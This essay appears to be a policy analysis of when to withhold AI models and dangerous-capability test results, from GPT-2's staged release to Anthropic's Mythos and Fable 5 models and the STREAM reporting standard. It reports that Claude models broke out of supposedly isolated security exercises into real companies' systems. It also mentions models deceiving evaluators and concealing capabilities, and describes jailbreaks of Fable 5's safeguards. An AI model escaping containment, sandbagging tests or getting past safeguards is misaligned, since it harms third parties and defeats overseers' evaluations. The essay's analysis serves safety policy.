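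The ability to shut a model down is valuable even when the model is probably harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 90 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing 200 units of harm. Publishing the weights then has an expected value of 9 − 20 = −11. If the developer runs the model itself, users might get only 7 units of good, but the developer could shut it down after a tenth of the harm, so the expected value is 6.3 − 2 = 4.3. Some harm would still be permanent, since attackers keep whatever the model gave them before the shutdown.

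### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained to predict the next word on text from 8 million web pages. On subjects common in its training data, it wrote something reasonable about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam. OpenAI withheld the full model and released a much smaller version with a technical paper. The company said it was not sure the decision was right, and that some researchers could reproduce the full model anyway.

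In May OpenAI settled on a plan it called staged release, which means publishing larger and larger versions of a model, with time between them to see how people use each one.

| 2019 | Parameters | Main grounds for the step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI's own judgement |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | Partners' first results, and more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
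| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and text little more convincing than the previous version's |

Between stages of the release, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave the unreleased versions to four research organisations under a legal agreement. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. In a Cornell study, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would.

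OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, but the company had estimated that a working system might need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. The gap matters because most writing is by people. If 1 article in 100 is machine-written and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine writing, then out of 10,000 articles it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. About five of every six flagged articles would have been written by people.

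By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It justified releasing the largest model by noting that readers rated that model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public. This was the right comparison for that decision, since nobody could take the 774-million version back. But the 355-million version had scored only 6.07. A developer that always compares a model with the last one it published can make a large change through a series of small ones, much as the nuclear official did by releasing 20 documents one at a time.

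OpenAI chose its own testers, who might have worried about losing access if they reported something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access.

### What critics said

Many researchers were annoyed that they could not check OpenAI's results without the code and training details. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the fast.ai website, set out a case for release, noting that OpenAI's concern was abusive text at scale and that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident of it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research could make lasting progress only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

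Seven years later, GPT-2 is far weaker than any free chatbot, and delaying its release probably prevented very little misuse. The delay probably also had few downsides, and it led AI researchers, who had rarely withheld their work, to argue about when they should.

Security researchers had long held that publishing flaws makes everyone safer, and many AI researchers assumed that the same was true of their own work. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, argues that whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a fix exists, and how easily the fix spreads. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers should not simply borrow the customs of computer security, because people's willingness to believe a well-written lie can't be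 patched the way software can.

This argument works well for GPT-2 but less well for Mythos Preview, whose main danger comes from software flaws that people can fix.

### The most optimistic holder decides

Several groups could have ended the GPT-2 experiment at any time. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, chose not to release the large model, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of a similar model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his own copy of the full GPT-2, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. But in August two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling replicated it, as *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports, and put their version online, which made the others' caution much less effective.

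Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. When several parties can each take an action on their own, and each judges its value with some error, the most optimistic one can act even if most of them rightly think it a mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five laboratories hold the same model and that publishing it would do one unit of net harm. Each laboratory's estimate is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one unit. Each laboratory then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 per cent with five laboratories and 82 per cent with ten. If publication required a majority vote of the five, the chance of wrongly deciding to publish would fall to 3 per cent.

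Real laboratories read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors overlap and the true figures would be lower. The curse also works in reverse, because if any one of five parties can block a beneficial publication, the most pessimistic of them decides. The Dutch export licence made roughly this possible for the bird flu paper. Bostrom and his colleagues recommended that people in this position defer somewhat to the group, for instance by voting. AI companies have no such vote, and competition law might make it awkward to hold one.

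### Competition and safety in one sentence

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of such models. It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

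Competition and safety are hard to separate as reasons for secrecy, because a training method that helps a rival would also help a careless or hostile developer. In an unusually direct answer, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

They can look at how a company withholds information. If safety is the reason, the company should be willing to show the details to a trusted, non-competing body, able to describe the misuse it fears, and more careful to withhold the dangerous parts than the merely valuable ones. A company worried mainly about rivals would have less reason to do any of this. The classification order bars officials from keeping information secret to restrain competition, but no such rule binds a company's decisions about its own models.

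Anthropic's recent models show that the motives for withholding can be mixed. The company's safeguards try to detect people who "distil" a model, which means training a rival on its answers. Anthropic says it worries that the rival could lack proper safeguards. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, a further measure covertly makes the model less useful to anyone who seems to be building a competing frontier model. Perhaps this slows down reckless developers, but it also slows down careful ones.

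### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company's main concern was the model's ability to write exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to break into a program. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this ability the next month.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the model with earlier ones in two tests. They first asked each model to write working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that had already been fixed in a newer version. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. They also ran models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no further than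 the third step, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

Anthropic employees with no security training asked Claude Mythos Preview one evening for a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a working exploit by morning. This suggests that the model could add to the risk of attacks by helping people who could not have written an exploit themselves. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this work. The ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning, so other companies making the same progress would probably get it too.

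Anthropic was testing its own product and had reason to make it sound powerful. *Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers saw the emphasis on danger as an attempt to persuade the market. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen public and private benchmarks to check whether the capabilities were overhyped. On exploits, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

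Epoch AI thought the advance in finding flaws was much less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded far more serious flaws than usual that spring, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, received one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The best-supported claim was therefore the one about exploits, which was also the most direct reason for limiting access.

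### Who got in

Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own and open-source systems, and would share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to 100 million dollars in free use, after which partners would pay 25 dollars per million input tokens (fragments of words) and 125 dollars per million output tokens.

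Anthropic said it wanted to let defenders secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available. This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that Anthropic was withholding the tool that finds and exploits flaws as well as the flaws themselves. It set no deadline, but said it eventually wanted to make equally capable models generally available, once it had better safeguards.

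In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to choose the first 200, but Anthropic also estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools. In the terms of the biology section, vetting preserved only a small share of the benefit. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that access for 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry".

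### Nine weeks later

In its expansion announcement of 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, and called its safeguards "robust enough". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version. The 2 June statement may have been out of date when it appeared, but even if it was accurate, an outsider who relied on it would have expected a much longer wait.

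Anthropic used a new method of withholding for Fable 5. Anyone could use the model, but separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test. Approved organisations could use Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards turned off.

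Anthropic has since loosened its restrictions. In September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs*, were cheaper and interfered less often with harmless requests. In October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Rivals were already close. GPT-5.5 was on sale to the public, and by the end of June the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its newer GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI has since released stronger models to the public.

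It is hard to say whether the delay prevented anything. Nobody has shown that outsiders used a Mythos-class model for the kind of catastrophic attack Anthropic feared, and GPT-5.5's release caused no such catastrophe. That could mean the danger was smaller than Anthropic thought, or that the safeguards and the early start worked. The early start was incomplete, because by November software makers had still not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

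The clearest harm came from Anthropic's own testing, and limiting who can buy a model does not protect against that. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models, one of them Mythos 5, broke into real companies' systems during security exercises that were supposed to be isolated from the internet.

### Added risk when the weights are public

Many developers publish their weights, and by 2024 officials were asking whether to stop them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Someone who claims that open models are dangerous should:

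1. say who would misuse the model, and how;
2. describe the risk that already exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. show evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most of the studies were incomplete. The research could not yet show how much risk open models added.

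In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US President on telecommunications, similarly compared the risk of public weights with the risk from closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions later, so it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

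Measured this way, the added risk from an open model shrinks whenever a strong closed model goes on sale. An open model that matched Fable 5 would add no risk by this measure, because Fable 5 is already public. But an attacker who asks Fable 5 for an exploit is switched to Opus 4.8 and can lose the account, while the same attacker could run the open model privately and train away its refusals. The baseline should therefore be what attackers can get out of the closed model, including by jailbreaking it, which may be far less than the model can do.

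### Export controls on models

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department tried to control model weights through its AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, roughly those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception, and that the rule did not cover open-weight models or closed models weaker than the best open ones. The rule therefore addressed the risk that a closed model would add beyond that of models already public.

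The rule never had much effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. But the department did not complete the rescission. It sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the unenforced rule was still legally in effect.

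A month later, on 12 June 2026, the department used its export powers to order Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

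Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models it had compared. It also trained a new classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

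Anthropic then proposed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that the industry score jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how little work they need and how easily people can find them. The first score, "capability gain", is the same as the added risk described in the opening section. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

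China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers putting restricted models on computers abroad but lets foreigners use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

Exempting public technology makes sense, since licensing cannot undo the release of a file that anyone can download. The exemption also creates an odd incentive, as did the American rule of 2025. A company may need permission to send its weights to one data centre abroad, but not if it has already posted them publicly.

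## Publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests

A developer that lets the public use a model still has to decide how much to publish about what the model can do. Before a major release, leading companies run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, such as with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They describe the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Outsiders use these reports to judge whether the release was reasonable, but an attacker could use them to learn what the model is good for and how to get it to help.

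The risk added by publishing test results depends on what a customer could already learn by asking the model, which is usually a lot. But testers often work on a version without safeguards, and some spend weeks finding the prompts and tools that get the best performance from it. Their reports can contain information no customer would get from the version on sale.

### The parts of a test report

| Part | What it could add for an attacker | What it gives everyone else |
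|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Little, unless it singles out one model | A comparison with other models |
| Human comparison | A sign that the model knows more than they do | A way to tell whether the score is high |
| Test questions | A list of the difficult steps, and sometimes hazardous facts | A check that the test measures the danger in question |
| Elicitation method | A recipe for getting the best out of the model | A check that the testers tried hard enough |
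| The model's answers | Instructions, if the answers are right | A check on the grading |
| Points where it failed | The steps on which not to trust it | The obstacles that remain |
| Safeguards | Weak spots to aim at | Evidence that the protections work |

Publishing the human comparison has little downside, and readers need it to interpret a score. Without it, a score of 44 per cent sounds mediocre, even though specialists average less.

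A list of a model's mistakes is sensitive because someone following the model's instructions would then know which steps are wrong, which would make its correct answers more useful.

Developers withhold some test questions because they contain hazardous facts. They also withhold questions because anything online may end up in a later model's training data, and that model could then score well by repeating memorized answers. This second reason has nothing to do with misuse, and developers who rely on it should say so. Publishing a single sample question with the sensitive words blacked out creates little risk of misuse or inflated scores.

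Elicitation means the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Deciding how much of this to publish is the hardest part, because the details that would show the testers tried hard are the ones an attacker would copy.

AI developers have a rough joint proposal for who should see what. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), published by their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends making a study's research question, general method, main findings and limits public. Detailed methods, elicitation techniques and full accounts of how an attack might proceed would go only to a trusted network of governments, researchers and other developers. Only the developer and the few bodies that need to know would see specific weaknesses until someone fixes them or a set time passes, such as 12 months.

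According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was not enough agreement to recommend it. The Forum suggests that developers could publish the hours they spent on elicitation and their general approach. Publishing the hours is a good compromise because it helps readers judge the effort and gives an attacker nothing to copy.

### Telling people where to look

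Some parts of a report, such as a correct recipe for a poison, would help an attacker wherever they appeared. Other parts contain no chemistry or biology but show an attacker which model to use or what kind of request gets through, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, block fewer sensitive biology questions than those on the American models it tested for comparison. This could help someone looking for a model that will answer such questions, but probably not much, since, as CAISI noted, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 such models and that trying a few questions on each takes an hour. Naming the one with the weakest safeguards would then save an attacker at most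 20 hours. Publishing the result also warns companies that offer the model to customers that they may need their own filters.

The state-run Chinese institute CAICT found high risks in some Chinese models but anonymised most of the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI. Anonymity avoids showing people who might misuse a model which ones are risky, but it also leaves customers unable to avoid those models and removes much of the developers' reason to fix them.

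The Frontier Model Forum recommends naming the tested model unless the findings could significantly increase biological risks. If the model is already public, the Forum recommends naming it even then, because outside experts can help fix the problem. When the decision to publish depends on the result, withholding information can reveal the result. If a developer prints sample answers for every model but one, readers can guess why, just as they could if the Department of Energy withheld guard numbers only for thinly guarded plants. The Forum's advice to publish the overall risk level in any case removes most of this problem, because readers then learn little more from the omission.

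### What STREAM asks for

In August 2025, researchers from several AI testing and policy groups proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance: which danger the test concerns, what score would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and a sample question with an answer.
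- Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how often graders agreed.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to get the best out of it.
- Performance: average or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how people did on the same test, who they were and how long they had, or why there is no such comparison.
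- Interpretation: what the developer concluded, what result would have changed that conclusion, how the model might improve within months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

Under STREAM, a report earns one point for each criterion it meets, half a point if it meets only the stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison that appears only in the paper that introduced the test. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a bad test if readers can see that it is bad.

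Several criteria allow developers to withhold sensitive details. Developers can black out most of a sample question, as long as readers can still tell how hard it is. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a fictional example that hides the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps but shows the form of the question and the approximate length of each deletion. Developers can also leave out tricks for defeating safeguards, sensitive details of their elicitation, and sensitive parts of any disagreement among staff.

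To get credit for details it leaves out, the developer must confirm in the report that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute. That party then attests that it has seen the withheld material and that the published account is fair. Readers still can't check the elicitation themselves, but they know that someone outside the company has checked it.

An outsider's attestation is better evidence that a test is sound if the outsider would have refused to vouch for a weak one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of tests are sound and the outsider approves every sound one.

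| Share of weak tests the outsider also approves | Chance that an approved test is sound |
|---|---|
| All | 70% |
| Half | 82% |
| One in ten | 96% |

Outside testers often get too little time and access to test a model thoroughly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that testers usually get days rather than weeks, and can often only question the model and read its output. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers working under these limits can miss dangerous abilities. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them more access, although a tester who can study the safety filters from the inside could also leak how to bypass those filters.

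A useful attestation would state what the outside reviewer saw, for how long, and what they could not check. It would make clear whether the reviewer only received the file or judged the elicitation adequate. The developer could also publish a hash of the withheld material, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so that any later change could be detected.

### What three reports left out

Two months after STREAM appeared, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to three model reports from that spring, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and 8 of those were fully met by one or more. No report met the other 7.

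No single test came close to the combined total. The best-documented test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. In the o3 report, one test met 11 of 20 and another 8 of 22. Reed and his colleagues were judging companies by STREAM, a standard they had helped write, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment first. They had also chosen reports with unusually detailed documentation. The reports predate the standard, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

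Three of the gaps show what readers lose:

- The o3 report gave scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which concerns problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version with one right answer to pick for each question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. The test's makers later ran a harder version in which the model has to pick every right answer. There, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier format had hidden an improvement.
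- The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level on the other three, although on one test the experts had taken a harder version.
- The Claude report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but no sample question. Readers could not tell whether it tested memory for facts or the ability to plan.

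None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a clear statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Security could explain why a company leaves out questions and elicitation details, but not why it leaves out a human comparison that anyone can look up.

Poor reporting is common beyond biology. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published test results on 5,816 AI models. In 96.5 per cent of cases, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold about half the time. Most of these tests measure ordinary skills such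 as mathematics, for which secrecy has no safety benefit.

### An outside tester's rules

SecureBio, which makes the virology test and examines unreleased models for biological risks, has published its rules for what it withholds. It removes protected intellectual property and hazardous material. It identifies hazardous material from its own list of requests that a model should refuse or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. Developers may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also states whether its redactions affect its conclusions, which every organisation that redacts a report could do with almost no effort.

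SecureBio also gives developers overall scores rather than results on each question, so that they can't train a model to pass. It keeps another set of questions that nobody outside the organisation sees. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the secret ones, it has probably seen the shared ones before.

SecureBio's published assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much a tester can reveal. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. One version scored 52.0 per cent on the harder virology test, with a margin of 0.3 points, and beat every expert who had taken it, though SecureBio noted that experts often answer only some of the questions in its tests. SecureBio also named the testing software, tools and reasoning setting it used. The Frontier Model Forum would share some of these details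 only with trusted networks.

The assessment describes failures without giving the prompts that caused them. The model often refused a task but still supplied part of the answer. On a task about getting past the screening of DNA orders, it refused at least partly in 23 per cent of attempts, but usually still submitted something partly correct. When SecureBio quotes such an answer, it replaces the dangerous goal and the names of suitable tools with descriptions in square brackets. SecureBio also reports that harmless-sounding wording sometimes weakened refusals. Reporting this draws attention to a weakness but reveals little, because rewording a request is one of the first things anyone would try.

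Three biologists also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the two versions. SecureBio did not systematically test whether someone could break the safeguards, and wrote that it was therefore unsure how well they would hold up against a highly motivated user.

### What national institutes should share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) discusses what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell similar institutes in other countries. It proposes that they decide by asking whether the information is a company's secret and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones.

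If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share by default, as with testing standards, testing software and definitions of what counts as an AI incident. If an answer is unclear, they should decide case by case, as with detailed test methods and test results after a model's release. They should not give the whole network company secrets, access to unreleased models, or test results before a model's release, though they might share some of these with a close ally.

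Detailed methods are the difficult case because they would help a new institute most, by letting it start testing at once, but a leak would show attackers how to draw out the same abilities. As with vetted scientists, every extra recipient raises the chance of a leak. Thurnherr marks many of the entries in this middle group as unclear and suggests splitting them into finer ones. Splitting them by level of detail seems most useful, since an institute can often share which skills it tested and how hard it tried without sharing the prompts.

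### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A model can do at least as well as it did on a test, and may be able to do better if the testers missed a prompt that would have worked or the model refused questions it could have answered. On one of SecureBio's tests, the older GPT-5.4 refused 35 per cent of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have made GPT-5.4 look weaker, although its score on the rest may be too high if it refused the harder questions.

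Testing a version without safeguards only partly solves this. Retraining a model to stop refusing can damage its other skills, and McCaslin and colleagues cite two OpenAI tests in which the version with safeguards scored higher.

A model may also notice signs that it is being tested and perform differently. China's latest AI safety framework lists models that deceive evaluators and conceal their capabilities among the risks, according to The Indian Express. A low score looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or held back. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers have a better chance of telling the two apart if they can read the model's written reasoning. However, that reasoning can be incomplete.

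The range widens again after publication, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. Better prompts, tools and surrounding software can each improve results as much as making the model considerably larger. STREAM therefore asks developers to predict how performance will change over the next 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 months if they publish the weights. The effects of combining a model with other tools are especially hard to foresee. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent using specialised biology software may have abilities that testers would not notice by examining the agent and the software separately.

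Test scores can also overstate the danger. A model may have memorised the questions or guessed well on a multiple-choice test. More importantly, a model that does well on a test may not help someone succeed at the real task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two studies that seem to disagree. In one, people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people worked in a real laboratory, and AI from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the whole task. Writing a plan is much easier than getting a result in the laboratory, so a score can be a lower bound on the skill it measures and still exaggerate the danger.

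### A 10 per cent chance of real help

The phrase "could reasonably be expected" in the UCNI and classification rules is awkward to apply to such a range of outcomes. It is better to consider each possible outcome and weight it by its probability. An official who relies on the most likely outcome may conclude that the model gives attackers no real help and publish everything, while one who relies on the worst outcome would publish almost nothing about any new model.

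Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and that otherwise it gives none. The developer can publish only the score, the score and the general method, or everything, including the questions, the exact prompts and the model's answers. If the model gives no real help, assume that publishing does no harm. If the model does help, publishing more detail does more harm, because readers learn how to get that help.

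| What the developer publishes | Benefit | Harm if the model gives real help | Expected harm at 10% | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 15 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Score with method | 35 | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| Everything | 45 | 600 | 60 | −15 |

The developer should publish the score with the method. Publishing everything would be best if the chance of real help were below 2 per cent, and publishing the score alone would be best if it were above about 22 per cent. If the developer had planned only for the most likely outcome, no help at all, it would have published everything, which is the worst choice in the table.

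Now suppose a better test becomes available, in which testers have longer to find good prompts and watch people do harmless laboratory work with and without the model. This test detects 90 per cent of models that give real help and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that don't.

| Result of the better test | How often it happens | Chance of real help afterwards | Best choice | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
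| Alarm | 18% | 50% | Score only | 10 |
| No alarm | 82% | 1.2% | Everything | 37.7 |

A test that narrows the range can justify either more openness or more secrecy. A developer who runs the test before deciding gets an average net value of 32.7 instead of 25, so waiting for the result makes sense if the test and the delay together reduce that value by less than 7.7 units.

The result depends on how good the test is. If the test detected only half of the dangerous models, the chance of real help after no alarm would be 5.8 per cent, and the developer should still hold back the details. A developer that tests half-heartedly and finds nothing should therefore not publish everything, even though its report would look as reassuring as one based on a thorough test.

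The estimate also has to cover the whole period when the details would be useful. If better tools are likely to raise the chance of real help from 1.2 to 5 per cent within a year, publishing everything now may be a mistake, because nobody can take back the prompts later. It is safer to publish the method first and add the details once the model is out of use or the weakness is fixed. This works less well for a model with public weights, because people can keep using old copies.

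The width of the range matters mainly for deciding whether to test further. In the example, a developer who is sure that the chance is 10 per cent would make the same choice as one who thinks it is equally likely to be 1 or 19 per cent. But the second developer has more to gain from evidence that would show which figure is right.

### What withholding costs

Outsiders can find errors in a test result only if the report includes enough detail. OpenAI had published both its virology score and the format of the test, so the test's makers could run the public model again and find that the score was misleading. If OpenAI had withheld either for safety reasons, the mistake would have been much harder to notice. That would have hurt OpenAI too, because a test that can't tell two models apart is a poor warning system.

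If a model is close to giving real help with biological weapons, publishing that result also gives companies that sell DNA and officials who plan for outbreaks time to prepare. The worked example leaves out this benefit, which is larger when the model is dangerous. Including it would strengthen the case for publishing at least the score and a plain description of the danger, even after an alarm.

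Developers can also use safety as an excuse to hide a weak test. A developer that tried ten prompts in an afternoon and one that spent two months can both say they are withholding elicitation details for security reasons. McCaslin and colleagues cite older cases in which companies hid or manipulated evidence about their products, including Volkswagen's emissions tests and the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker obscured data on heart risks for five years. Nobody has shown that an AI developer has done the same with a dangerous-capability test, but an outsider who sees only a score couldn't tell if one had.

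The risk of misuse is a less convincing reason for withholding details when a company publishes no results. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, it found a published safety result specific to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine had such a result by launch day. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

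These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not credit a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. If a company tests the largest of ten versions and publishes the result, only one of the ten counts as having published results. The companies may also have run tests that they did not publish. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, and it gave no comparable figures for American developers.

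The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in what a second tier of companies disclosed about risk assessment, compared with the top three. That tier included both American companies (xAI and Meta) and Chinese ones (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud).

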